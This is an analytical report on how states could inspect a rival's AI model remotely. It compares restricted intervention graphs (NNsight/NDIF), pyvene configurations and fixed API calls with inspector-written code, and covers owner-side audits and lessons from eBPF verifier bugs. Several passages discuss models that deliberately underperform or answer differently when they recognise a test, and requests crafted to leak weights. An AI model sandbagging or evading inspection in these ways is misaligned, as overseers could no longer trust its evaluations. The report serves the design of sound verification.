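# Restricted intervention languages and inspector-written code in AI model verification

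## What a model inspection interface is and what each side fears

A model inspection interface lets an outside party test an AI model while the model stays on its owner's machines. Some AI companies already offer limited forms of it to customers and safety researchers. Making one work between states would be harder. A government that has signed an agreement on AI may want to check a rival's model, which the rival will not hand over. The inspector (the foreign party that designs the tests and judges the answers) must therefore send its tests to the owner (the state or developer that holds the model and runs them). The inspector can write the tests in a restricted language, a notation with a fixed set of operations, so that the owner can check a request before running it. Or it can send ordinary program code, which can test more but is harder for the owner to vet.

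The United States and China have so far agreed on much less than model inspection. In September 2026 they settled on a dialogue about advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these include no means of verification or enforcement. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the mistrust around the talks, including accusations of AI theft. A model owner who already suspects the other side of stealing models will also be suspicious of its test code.

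### Weights, activations and hooks

A language model turns input text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them. The final step gives a score to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what each layer does. Training sets these numbers, and they stay the same for every input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing an input, so they change with every prompt. A neuron is one position in a layer where an activation appears.

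Anyone with a chat window can ask a model questions. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call this sampling and distinguish it from inspecting a model's internals and from modifying them. An intervention reads or changes activations during a run to see what they do. The usual tool is a hook, a short function that a programmer attaches to a chosen point in the network. When the calculation reaches that point, the software passes the current activations to the hook, then continues with the values the hook leaves in place.

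*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which Llama-3.1-8B, a model anyone can download from Meta, receives the prompt "The truth is the". A hook in a middle layer sets three neurons to the value 10 at the last position of the prompt. This inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces, say, "lie" instead of "truth", although the prompt and weights are unchanged. The paper uses the example to compare two ways of writing the same code and reports no statistics for it, so it illustrates the method but provides little evidence about how language models handle truth.

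Questioning a model shows what it does on the inputs someone thought to try, and interventions can test a claim about how it does this. In an ablation, researchers set part of the model to zero, or to its average value, and see what breaks. In patching, they copy activations from one run into another. They also train small classifiers, called probes, to predict some feature of the model or its input from the activations. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can ablate part of a model without knowing the values this erases, and can train a probe on activations without viewing them. An inspector may therefore be able to learn from activations that never leave the owner's building.

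### Sending the test to the model

Structured access means letting outsiders use a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the observation that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can copy, and a tool that does work on the right computer. A developer can let others use the tool and keep the file. He argues that releasing part of the information is a poor substitute, because no amount of it limits the recipient to harmless uses. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because it worried about offensive output. Users got no text at all unless they found a replacement for the code online, which gave them the model's full output. A developer can also switch off access to a service, but nobody can recall published information once it spreads.

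Shevlane sketches the basic arrangement for research on a model's internals. An outside researcher uploads a tool that automates the analysis, and the developer runs it on the model and sends back the results. He leaves open how deep the analysis could go before the results revealed enough to help someone recreate the model.

This is remote execution, and it exists as working software. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an academic service that hosts large open models, receives an experiment from a researcher's computer, runs it alongside the model, and returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare its speed with that of Petals, a system that spreads a model over many volunteers' machines, and find NDIF clearly faster. With Petals, a researcher who wants to intervene has to receive the activations, change them locally and send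 them back. For the owner of a secret model, the larger difference would be that the Petals method puts raw activations on the inspector's computer at every intervention. NDIF's basic design also allows raw activations to reach the inspector, because a researcher can mark any intermediate value for saving. Returning only the saved values therefore protects the owner only if somebody limits what can be saved.

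Bucknall and Trager studied what access to models AI safety researchers need, reviewing 66 papers and interviewing 12 researchers. Of the 25 papers on interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, 14 used models built by the researchers' own organisation and nine used openly available ones. Two mixed several kinds of access, and none relied solely on an online interface to someone else's model. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide whether a project happened at all. Bucknall and Trager recommend "research APIs", interfaces that give trusted outsiders the least access their work requires.

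That minimum is hard to identify from Bucknall and Trager's own interviews. One researcher said interpretability would for now need "full code access to the model in some complicated way". Another thought it possible to map where in a model a given behaviour arises without seeing the actual numbers, and a third objected that any such service would reveal much of the architecture, such as the number and sizes of the components. The core features that Bucknall and Trager recommend include fine-tuning and a view of the model's output scores, but not access to activations.

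Nearly all of this work assumes a company and a researcher who are willing to cooperate. RUSI (2026), the British defence institute, explicitly excludes government regulators and law enforcement from its paper on secure access for third parties. Even when the two sides cooperate, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still get inconsistent access, information they often cannot verify, and days rather than weeks to do the job. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that external evaluations currently depend almost entirely on goodwill. Two rival states could use the same mechanism, but they could not rely on that goodwill.

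### Why a state would ask

States may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot tell whether others are doing the same, since restraint on one side only could leave that side weaker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that had not yet gone through formal peer review, starts from this problem and divides verification into two tasks. The inspector must check that the declared uses of large computing clusters comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The first task involves checking whether a declaration is accurate (whether the owner really trained and ran this model) and whether the model, data and code it describes have the required properties. Undeclared uses may be hidden in data centres that the inspector knows about or in ones that it does not.

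An inspection interface helps check the properties of declared models but cannot find undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will pick the route least likely to be detected, so even an excellent interface would add little if State B could train a forbidden model in an unlisted building. But a regime that accounted for every chip would still need some way to examine the models trained on those chips.

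Suppose State A and State B have agreed not to deploy any language model that can give expert help with building a biological weapon. State B declares its newest model and asserts that it lacks this skill. State A's inspectors question the model and get poor answers. The model may never have learned the subject, or it may have learned it and later been trained to refuse or to answer as if it had not, in which case somebody might undo that training. State B may also have made the model do badly whenever the input looks like a test. Scher and Thiergart count deliberate underperformance, by developers or by models themselves, among the unsolved problems of evaluation, and suspect that its absence may be impossible to prove in sufficiently advanced systems. State A therefore wants to look at the model's activations, and to change some of them to see whether the missing skill appears. State B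 might agree to this in principle, provided the weights stay where they are.

### Four fears

State B worries most about theft of the weights, which are a developer's most valuable possession and fit in a file. A thief could also do without the file by training a new model on the outputs of the existing one, which is why Shevlane suggests quotas on queries. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner confirm that the tests can output only very little, such as "pass" or "fail". It is unknown how much each additional kind of access adds to the danger. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the effect of intermediate forms of access on model theft as a question for future research.

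State B also has to fear damage. A request that runs on its computers could overwrite the weights, tie up expensive chips, or access other programs and data on the same network. Operators take precautions against such damage even when they trust their users. NDIF gives its users a copy of a model's parameters and keeps their interventions from permanently changing the original. Garçon, an internal research system at Anthropic, let researchers attach arbitrary code to a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues judge it unsafe for several users to share one running model under those conditions, so each user needed a separate one, even though they all worked at the same company.

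State A fears missing a violation even if everyone behaves correctly. The inspectors may look for the wrong thing, or fail to draw out a model capability that a more patient user would find in a month. Any limit State B places on the tests makes this more likely.

State A also fears false answers. State B runs the machines, so it could load a cleaner model for the day of the inspection, recognise a test and fake the reply, or alter the results before sending them. Scher and Thiergart propose comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the weights and code, to confirm that the inspected model is the one in use. They would compute the hashes in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state. The choice between a restricted language and ordinary code doesn't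 address this fear, because State B could run a test written in either one on a different model.

Measures that ease one side's fears tend to worsen the other's. If State A shows its tests in advance, State B can check that they can't be used to steal or damage anything, but it can also prepare the model to pass them, as Baker and colleagues warn. Showing the tests can also expose State A's secrets, since a list of questions about weapons reveals what it knows and what it is looking for. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting both parties' secrets as a mostly narrow technical problem, and designing tests that measure what they should as a long scientific one. If they are right, State A's fear of missing something will last longer than the other fears.

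### From a fixed list to unreviewed code

The possible interfaces lie on a scale, according to how much freedom the inspector has in composing a request.

| Interface | What State A sends | What State B can check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of tests | The name of a test that both sides approved earlier | Every test, once, before inspections begin |
| Configurable calls | A type of test with a choice of layer, input and settings | Whether the settings lie within agreed limits |
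| Intervention graph | A list of operations and the places in the model where they attach | Each operation, each place, and each value marked for return |
| Reviewed code | A program that State B reads before running it | Whatever its engineers can work out by reading |
| Unreviewed code | Any program | Nothing; it must rely on barriers around the program |

What Baker and colleagues call hard-coded tests are at the top of the scale. These are software with all the analysis specified in advance, so somebody has to guess today how a model might hide a skill two years from now. Configurable calls resemble pyvene, a library that collects or overwrites a model's activations according to settings the researcher chooses. Pyvene's developers built it for models on the researcher's own computer, but a model's owner could offer a similar menu remotely.

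The intervention graph is a middle option. It is a data structure that lists operations to insert into the model's computation, and software on the owner's side, called the interpreter, runs them. Whether it works as a compromise depends on which operations it can include. NNsight, the library that prepares graphs for NDIF, supports all 217 of the basic operations on arrays of numbers in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. Its users can also write training loops and updates to the weights. The owner would have to remove most of this to make it a restricted language.

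Several proposals already use reviewed code. Scher and Thiergart propose a trusted execution environment that would run a program after both sides agreed to it. Bucknall and Trager describe an OpenMined plan in which auditors write their program against a mock model and then have it run on the real one. Garçon is an example of an interface that runs unreviewed code.

The number of rounds and the volume of output matter as much as the position on this scale, and the parties can choose each separately. Baker and colleagues distinguish tests fixed in advance from auditing in which people, or perhaps AI agents, design each new test in light of earlier findings. An inspector limited to configurable calls but allowed a hundred rounds may find more than one who can send any program, but only once. An unreviewed program confined so that it can output only one "yes" or "no" could disclose less about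 State B's model than a fully audited graph that returns a million activations.

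## How an intervention graph is built, sent and run

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented the intervention graph at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025, along with NNsight, which prepares the graph, and NDIF, which runs it. NNsight has since moved to ordinary Python code, but the 2025 design is still useful for thinking about inspections because each request is data that the owner could read entry by entry.

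### Recording the experiment

The researcher writes in Python and needs no copy of the weights. NNsight first downloads a "meta" version of the model, which has the names and shapes of all the parts but placeholders instead of weights. It then wraps each part in an object whose input and output stand for the activations that will enter and leave that part when the model runs.

The researcher writes the experiment inside a block of code called the tracing context. Python normally runs each line immediately, but inside this block NNsight only records it. When the researcher asks for a layer's output, which does not exist yet, NNsight supplies a stand-in. Any operation on the stand-in adds a node to the graph and produces another stand-in.

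The example in which three altered neurons turn "truth" into "lie" takes three lines:

```
with lm.trace("The truth is the"):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

Earlier lines define "lm" as Llama-3.1-8B, "mlp" as one step in layer 16, and "neurons" as a list of the numbers 394, 5490 and 8929. In Python, the index -1 refers to the last position, here the last position of the prompt. NNsight records five nodes from these lines.

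| Node | Where its value comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| get(mlp.input) | The model, at layer 16 | Fetches the activations about to enter this step |
| slice | The node above | Selects the three neurons at the last position |
| set(10) | The node above | Writes 10 in those places, so that the model continues with the new values |
| get(lm.output) | The model, after its final layer | Fetches the scores for the next word |
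| save | The node above | Keeps the scores for return to the researcher |

The graph ends there, and the researcher's own computer picks the candidate with the highest score, "lie". The saved output has a score for each of the roughly 128,000 words and word fragments in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, at every position in the prompt, so the researcher downloads hundreds of thousands of numbers to get one word. If the graph also made the selection, the researcher would get the same answer by downloading a single number.

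In the July 2024 version of the paper by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the code in the opening figure sets the neurons to 5, while the graph beside it sets them to 10. This is only a slip in an illustration, but in a real inspection State B would need to check the graph rather than the code, because the graph runs on State B's machines and State A's Python never leaves State A.

### Reading and writing without going in circles

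Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe a model's computation as a graph *C* = (*V*, *A*, *E*). *V* is a set of variable nodes, which hold values such as the prompt, the weights and the activations. *A* is a set of apply nodes, which each carry out one operation, such as a multiplication. *E* is the set of arrows, which run from each value to the operations that use it and from each operation to the value it produces. The scheme comes from Theano, an older toolkit for neural networks. Theano allows an operation to have several outputs. NNsight allows only one, but this doesn't limit what a graph can represent, since an operation can bundle its outputs into one value for later operations to unpack.

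The arrows in *C* never lead back to where they started, so there is always an order in which the computer can do the work. An intervention adds a second graph, with its own values *V*′ and operations *A*′, and two kinds of arrow that join it to the model:

- A getter runs from a value *v* in *V* to an operation *a*′ in *A*′. It brings an activation into the intervention.
- A setter runs from a value *v*′ in *V*′ to an operation *a* in *A*. It gives the model a new value to work with.

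The combined graph must also have no cycles, so an intervention cannot use a value to change any operation on which that value depends. Suppose a getter reads *v*, and the intervention uses it to compute a value that a setter sends to *a*. If the model's own arrows lead from *a* to *v*, computing *v* would require already having *v*. A request can therefore read layer 10 and write to layer 20, but it cannot read layer 20 and write to layer 10 in the same run.

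In the "truth" example, a getter and a setter both attach to the same step in layer 16. This creates no cycle, because the getter reads the activations before they enter the step and the setter supplies the values the step then uses. The other getter reads the final scores and feeds no setter.

Patching can also be done in a single run. One of the paper's examples gives the model two unfinished sentences together, about the cities where the Colosseum and the Louvre are located. The graph copies the early-layer activations at the end of "Colosseum" to the matching place in the Louvre sentence. The model then completes that sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris".

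The ban on cycles applies to each run separately. NNsight's sessions send several runs as one request and let later runs use values from earlier ones, so an inspector could read layer 20 in one run and write the result to layer 10 in the next. The ban ensures that the computer can carry out a request, but it barely limits what an inspector can do and does not protect secrets.

### On the owner's machines

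When the tracing context ends, NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a text format for structured data, and sends it to NDIF. NDIF queues the request and passes it to the service that runs the chosen model. A large model occupies several processors, each of which starts only after receiving the complete graph.

NDIF then interleaves the graph with the model, switching between the two as they run. It puts a hook on each part of the model that the graph reads or changes, and each hook runs the nodes that depend on that part. In the example, the model runs normally up to layer 16, pauses while the software writes the three tens, and then continues to the final scores. If the model generates several words, it uses the same parts repeatedly, and the nodes attached to them can run each time. The software removes the hooks afterwards.

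Several processors may each hold part of the same set of activations. NDIF joins the parts before passing them to the graph and splits them again afterwards, so a researcher does not need to know how the operator has divided the model.

The software deletes each intermediate value when no remaining node needs it, and "save" prevents this deletion. A single processor, which coordinates the others, sends the saved values to the researcher, so State B would have one output channel to monitor. The data sent through it could be small. In their comparison with Petals, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues had the server calculate the effect of patching and return only that measure.

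Patching on Llama-3.1-70B took about 2.4 seconds through NDIF. It took 2.0 seconds on a machine reserved for the experiment, but the researchers first had to load the model, which took 44 seconds. In an inspection, State B's engineers would probably need far longer to read a graph than their machines would need to run it.

### A restricted language can be large

A request with five nodes is easy to check, but NNsight supports 217 array operations, which users can combine into much longer requests. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that NNsight can express any experiment that PyTorch can.

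NNsight can also intervene in the backward pass, in which PyTorch works backwards through the model after an ordinary run to calculate gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in one number would affect a chosen result, such as the model's error. In one example on a tiny network, the graph sets the gradients at one layer to zero and doubles those at another.

Gradients also make training possible, since they indicate which way to adjust each number. One of the paper's examples trains an addition to Llama-3.1-70B that makes it answer "Paris" to a blank prompt. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to a layer's output. If *x* is the layer's input and *y* its normal output, the corrected output is

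*y* + *xAB*

where *A* and *B* are here two new tables of numbers. If *x* and *y* each contain *d* numbers, *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *d* columns. The example sets *r* to 4. For a layer with *d* = 8,000, training would then adjust 64,000 numbers, whereas a full table of corrections would have 64 million. The server creates *A* and *B*, works through 100 copies of the training example in batches of ten, adjusts the tables after each batch, and returns them to the researcher. Another piece of sample code trains a probe on Llama-3.1-405B, going through its data 50 times.

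A restricted language limits the kinds of operation in a request, but not necessarily its length or effects. A graph that ran training on State B's processors for days could be as valid as the one with five nodes. State B could refuse all training, which would make requests much easier to check. State A would probably object, because brief training is one way to find out whether a model that refuses to discuss biological weapons contains information about them.

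### What NDIF's protections cover

NDIF's developers wanted many academics to share each running model, because loading a separate one for every user would tie up too many processors. Their protections, such as letting each user work on a copy of the weights, mainly stop users from disturbing one another. NDIF also accepts requests only from people whom the model's publisher has authorised, because NNsight must first fetch the meta version from Hugging Face, a website where publishers control access to their models.

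In the published design, users take turns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users. They planned to let several users share a single run, with software tracking which activations belonged to which user. Two states inspecting the same model in a shared run would have to trust the software to keep their tests separate.

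*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a second installation, a server in Ansbach, Germany, that the team set up in cooperation with the NDIF team and opened to 16 researchers for about six weeks. Use rose to more than 700 requests in a day, most of which the server processed successfully. Models sometimes froze, and those that occupied several processors occasionally crashed, which Heithoff and colleagues attribute to access to shared parameters. The participants were interpretability researchers who wanted the server to work, so the trial provides little evidence of how it would withstand someone trying to break it.

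These protections also don't keep the weights secret from users, because anyone who can read the copy learns the same numbers as in the original. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list access to a model's parameters among NNsight's main features. That is harmless for the open models at NDIF. For secret models, Bau (2024), one of NDIF's designers, proposes in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* that the service limit how much data can leave it. The limit would be so low that stealing a very large model would take the combined allowance of all users for many months or years. He presents this as something NDIF will make possible, so State B could not assume that the existing software would do it.

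### Configurations and fixed calls

Other software gives the researcher less freedom, which makes requests shorter and easier to check. In the pyvene library, a request is mostly a configuration that names a layer, a component of that layer and a type of intervention. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *pyvene*, contrast this with earlier libraries in which researchers write each intervention as code. Pyvene's built-in types include replacing activations, adding to them and collecting them for later analysis. A researcher can also combine interventions, for example to replace activations in layer 8 and collect the resulting activations in layer 10.

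One of their examples sets three numbers to zero inside GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, while it processes "The capital of Spain is". The configuration specifies layer 0, the output of one of its components, and replacement as the type of intervention. The command that starts the run supplies the prompt, the position in the prompt, the locations of the three numbers and the zeros that replace them. State B could compare the configuration with a list of permitted layers, components and types of intervention. It would also have to check the command, which contains much of the experiment.

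Pyvene also lets researchers write new types of intervention in Python. Wu and colleagues' example only multiplies activations by 0.3, but the same mechanism accepts more complicated code. State B would have to refuse such additions or review each one as a program.

The choice of permitted types affects what State A can conclude. Wu and colleagues examined where Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, represents gender. They used sentences in which a man's or woman's name should lead the model to continue with "he" or "she". Probes identified the gender from the activations with 100 per cent accuracy at almost every place they tried, but interventions trained to make the model switch pronouns identified far fewer places. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use for the task. If State B let State A collect activations but not change them, State A could easily mistake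 such information for the cause of the model's behaviour.

Configurations and graphs can also be combined. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that pyvene could run on top of NNsight, and Stanford NLP's *NDIF Integration* gives sample code for this, although it describes remote execution as still under construction. State B could therefore accept only completed configurations and convert them into graphs with its own software. State A could no longer compose new operations, but State B would not have to analyse an unfamiliar graph for every test.

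Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows what an interface with only fixed calls looks like. Customers use it to train openly available models further, and InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) covered its release in October 2025. The guide to the service, Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, lists a few main calls:

- "forward_backward" runs the customer's data through the model and calculates gradients.
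- "optim_step" uses the gradients to update the model.
- "sample" generates text.
- "save_state" stores the current state of the training.

For most purposes, customers of Thinking Machines' training service can choose a loss function by name, according to the company's notes. The service trains models only with LoRA.

NNsight and Tinker can both train a LoRA correction. NNsight sends the training loop to the server as part of the request, while Tinker leaves it in a program on the customer's computer, which issues one call after another. If State A used a service like Tinker, State B would see the data and the calls but not the program that decides what to try next. State A could therefore keep some of its methods secret, which would be harder with a graph that contained the whole analysis.

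The main drawback for State A is that none of Tinker's main calls can read or change the activations in a chosen layer. State A could test whether extra training brought out a hidden skill, but it could not search for signs of the skill inside the model. State B would have to make changes too, because Tinker lets customers download the weights of the models they have trained. It would also need to limit the number of calls. State A's program could make thousands in a row, choosing each based on the previous answers, and State B could approve every call without recognising what the calls accomplished together.

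## What the owner can check before a graph runs, and what the check reveals

State B could have software check every intervention graph, leaving its engineers to read only the doubtful ones. The software would need further checks because the ban on cycles does not protect secrets. The graph contains most of the information needed for these checks.

### Five checks

State B would first write a policy. This would list the operations a request may use, the places in the model where it may read or write, the values it may return, and limits on computation and output. The software would then take each request through five steps:

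1. Compare every node with the policy, and refuse the request if any operation, place or setting is missing from the list.
2. Join the request to the model's own graph and look for cycles. The software repeatedly removes a node that has no arrows coming from the nodes still present. If it can remove them all, the order of removal is an order in which the computer can do the work. If it gets stuck, there is a cycle.
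3. Calculate the shape of every value, meaning how many numbers it holds and in what arrangement, and use the shapes to estimate the cost. Multiplying a table of *m* rows and *k* columns by one of *k* rows and *n* columns takes about 2*mkn* arithmetic operations.
4. Label whatever the request reads from the model, for example "weights" or "activations, layer 16". The result of each operation receives the labels of all its inputs. If the request writes a labelled value back into the model, the label follows it through the remaining layers. The policy specifies which labels a saved value may have, and which operations must come first.
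5. Add up the output. For each saved value, the software multiplies the number of entries by the bits in each entry and by the number of times the request saves it.

Suppose State B's model is the size of Llama-3.1-8B, whose layers pass on 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. State A sends 200 multiple-choice questions about biology. It suspects that one component of layer 16 makes the model answer worse than it can, so its graph sets that component's output to zero. The graph then finds the highest-scoring of the four answer letters for each question, compares these choices with State A's answer key, and returns the number correct.

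State B should refuse a different request that looks just as simple. This request takes a column of 4,096 weights from layer 16, writes it over the activations leaving the final layer, and saves the scores for the next word. The model calculates those scores from the copied column, so they reveal information about those weights even though they look like ordinary scores. State B's policy might still let inspectors read weights for a limited purpose, such as measuring how much a table of weights has changed between two versions of the model.

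| Step | Counting correct answers | Copying out weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Passes | Passes, because inspectors may read weights for some purposes |
| Cycles | None | None |
| Shapes and cost | Shapes fit; about 320 trillion operations, nearly all to run the model itself | Shapes fit, since the column has exactly 4,096 numbers; low cost |
| Labels | The saved count depends on the scores only through the choice of letters and the comparison | The saved scores have the label "weights", so the software refuses the request |
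| Output | A number from 0 to 200, less than 8 bits | About 128,000 scores of 16 bits each, or 2 million bits |

The compute estimate for the first request assumes 100 word fragments per question and two operations per weight per fragment. If the second request saved only the highest-scoring word, its output would shrink to 17 bits and might fit within the budget, but the owner could still recognize the request by its label.

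State B could not take all of these checks from the existing software. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues state the ban on cycles as a rule that no path may lead from the operation a setter changes to the value a getter reads. If State B applied this rule to every pair of setter and getter in a request, it would wrongly reject the "truth" example, which changes layer 16 and then reads the final scores. State B can check for cycles correctly by sorting the whole combined graph.

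NNsight can calculate shapes by passing placeholders with a size but no contents through the model. It does this to help researchers find mistakes before they submit a request. State B would have to repeat the calculation itself rather than accept State A's results. Some shapes depend on the data. An operation that selects all activations above 5 might return none or all of them, so the audit would have to assume the largest possible output or refuse the operation.

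The labels can fail if values travel by routes that the arrows do not show. NNsight has special operations called Protocols, which can read the whole graph and keep information in a shared store, so one Protocol could put an activation there and another could read it. State B would need to remove the store or write a labelling rule for every Protocol that uses it. It would also have to look for outputs other than saved values. The LoRA example in the paper uses a "log" command to print one of the trained tables after each step, and anything printed where State A can see it counts as output.

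### Why the audit finishes

In a finite graph without cycles, the software can check each node once, after checking all the nodes that lead to it. The audit time therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. The graph also finishes running, provided that each permitted operation finishes.

An ordinary program can repeat instructions until a condition is met, which may never happen. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

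The proof is short enough to apply to State B's problem. Suppose State B had a perfect checker that could decide whether any given program would return the model's first weight. Take an arbitrary program *P* and write a new program that does two things:

1. Run *P* and throw away its result.
2. Return the first weight.

The new program returns the weight if *P* stops and nothing if *P* runs forever. A perfect checker would therefore determine whether *P* stops. Turing showed that this is impossible in general, so no perfect checker can exist.

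Some program checking can still be useful. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory and time, whereas State B could stop every program after an hour. In principle, it could then work out everything the program might do, but there would usually be far too many possibilities to go through. State B could also use a cautious checker, which approves a program only when it can show that the program is safe. Rice's theorem allows this, but the checker would refuse some safe programs.

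The graph audit is also conservative. If a request subtracts a weight from itself, the result is always zero and reveals nothing, but it still has the label "weights". The audit can finish quickly because it only checks which values could affect an output, not exactly how they affect it.

### Loops, custom functions and training

State A will want to write requests that a simple list of operations cannot express. A loop with a fixed number of repetitions is easy to allow, because the software can copy its contents that many times and check the result as a longer graph. Likewise, if a request reads layer 16 while the model generates 500 tokens, the attached nodes run once per token, so the audit must multiply their resource use and output by 500.

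Choices inside a loop are harder to audit. If each repetition can go one of two ways, 20 repetitions have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible paths. A cautious auditor can merge the paths and assume that a value depends on everything it might depend on, but will then refuse more safe requests. A loop that continues until the model gives a certain answer has no fixed length, so State B would have to set a maximum number of repetitions.

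Linux has had a comparable restricted language, the extended Berkeley Packet Filter (eBPF), since 2014. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A malicious program there could take over the computer, so software called the verifier checks each program first. According to the documentation for the Linux kernel's *eBPF verifier*, it first rejects loops, much as the graph audit rejects cycles, and then simulates every possible path. The developers later accepted loops with a limited number of repetitions from privileged users. According to a note in the history of the Linux kernel's *bpf* code, the relaxed check did not work correctly in all situations, and the developers had to fix it.

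*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024) explains how the verifier handles such loops. It checks the repetitions one by one and rejects the program if the total number of instructions examined reaches a limit. It skips a path when an earlier one has already covered an equivalent situation, but branches inside a loop often prevent this. For some loops without a known length, the verifier relies on approved functions that always eventually signal an end, so whoever allows such a loop has to trust those functions as well as the verifier.

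If a custom function arrives as program code, Rice's theorem applies again for State B. The audit can check the size of the function's inputs and outputs, but it has no complete method for establishing what the function does in between. State A's software can avoid this problem by translating the function into permitted operations before sending it. NNsight does this in its training example, where the formula for the LoRA correction becomes ordinary nodes in the graph.

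Training makes the labels less informative. Gradients depend on weights and activations in many layers, so once a training step has used them to adjust the LoRA tables, the tables do too. The audit still finishes, but it shows only that the tables may contain information about much of the model. With the dimensions from the earlier LoRA example, returning the tables would give State A 64,000 numbers, or about a million bits at 16 bits each. State B could instead keep the tables on its own machines and return only the number of questions that the retrained model answers correctly. State B would then rely mainly on the output count for protection, since it could no longer use the labels to distinguish harmless results from dangerous ones.

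### Faults in the checker and the interpreter

Even if the audit is correct, State B still relies on the interpreter to carry out each operation as the audit assumes. If a permitted slice operation had a bug that let it read past the end of its input, an approved graph could fetch numbers that the policy does not allow. The record of eBPF shows how often and where faults appear in the software around a restricted language.

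In *eBPF Security in the Wild*, Chen, Ming and colleagues (2026) collected 2,766 vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. They attribute 19 per cent to the verifier and 8 per cent to the compiler, which translates approved programs into instructions for the processor. Two-thirds were in the runtime, the code that approved programs use while they run, so a perfect verifier would have left most of the vulnerabilities in place. Most of the cases came from repairs in the kernel's code history, and many may never have been useful to an attacker.

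State B could avoid some of these problems by using an interpreter that runs one request at a time on machines reserved for inspections. This would leave fewer opportunities for runtime faults in coordinating simultaneous activities, which were involved in 135 of the 642 cases that Chen and colleagues studied more closely. The interpreter would also need far fewer connections to other software than eBPF has.

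Chen and colleagues describe a verifier fault that bears directly on how State B should write its policy. Some kernel functions return the address of a piece of memory, or zero if none is available. A program must not do arithmetic on this result before checking which it has received. The verifier enforced this rule with a list of forbidden types and allowed any type not on the list. In Linux 5.8, the developers added a new type but did not add it to the list.

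An attacker could then copy such a result, add 1 to the copy, and test whether the original was zero. If it was, the verifier also treated the copy as zero, although its value was now 1. Attackers could use this mismatch to read and write memory at will. A list of permitted types would have blocked the new one until somebody approved it. State B's audit should likewise reject unfamiliar operations, particularly if its engineers expect to keep adding new ones.

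Even a checker that enforces its rules correctly can accept unsafe programs if the rules are too permissive. *Heimdall* (2026) identifies nine classes of bugs in programs that the verifier accepts. In one case, a program that recorded users' commands also sent out leftover memory containing what looked like kernel addresses. The verifier normally rejects programs that read memory they have not filled, but it exempts certain privileged monitoring programs. State B might grant inspectors similar exemptions if they complained that the policy prevented an important test.

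Cautious rules can reject safe programs, which makes extra work for the people who submit them. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into 800 bytes of memory. If the first record has length *u*, the second starts at *u* and can occupy at most 800 − *u* bytes, so together they always fit. But the verifier calculates the ranges of the starting point and the remaining length separately. Each could be anything from 0 to 800, so the verifier adds the two maximums to get 1,600 and rejects the program. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) documents how developers rearrange safe programs to get them past the verifier, often without knowing which part to change.

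State A could face the same frustration, and every rejected draft would show State B more of what State A was trying to test. State B could prevent this by giving State A a copy of the audit software. State A would then revise its request privately and submit only a version that passed.

Alternatively, the person submitting a program can include a proof that it is safe. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is usually much easier. For the program with the two records, a 33-step proof of 852 bytes is enough. Cai and colleagues examined an experimental proof checker that other researchers had built to extend the Linux verifier, and found 13 bugs in the checker's roughly five thousand lines of code. The checker accepted some steps without examining them, so an attacker could forge a proof for an unsafe program.

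Cai and colleagues then wrote a replacement, Keel, and proved that it accepts only valid arguments and that its time and memory use grow at most linearly with the size of its input. It also ran 1.3 times as fast as the original in total. This is encouraging for State B, whose audit could be a fairly small program. But Keel's guarantees depend on the correctness of the compiler, the part of the verifier that states the safety condition, and several other components. An equivalent proof for State B's audit would not cover the interpreter or the many PyTorch operations beneath it.

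### What State B learns from a request

State B receives 200 questions and an answer key so that it can audit the request about biology. The request reveals what State A's experts know, and also that State A suspects a particular component in layer 16. State B could retrain its next model to keep the same knowledge elsewhere, or to fail those questions even with that component switched off.

The request might also expose an informant. Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies among the sources that could reveal violations. If an engineer told State A where the model hides its knowledge, and State A then asked to test exactly that place, State B could work out that somebody had talked, and perhaps who.

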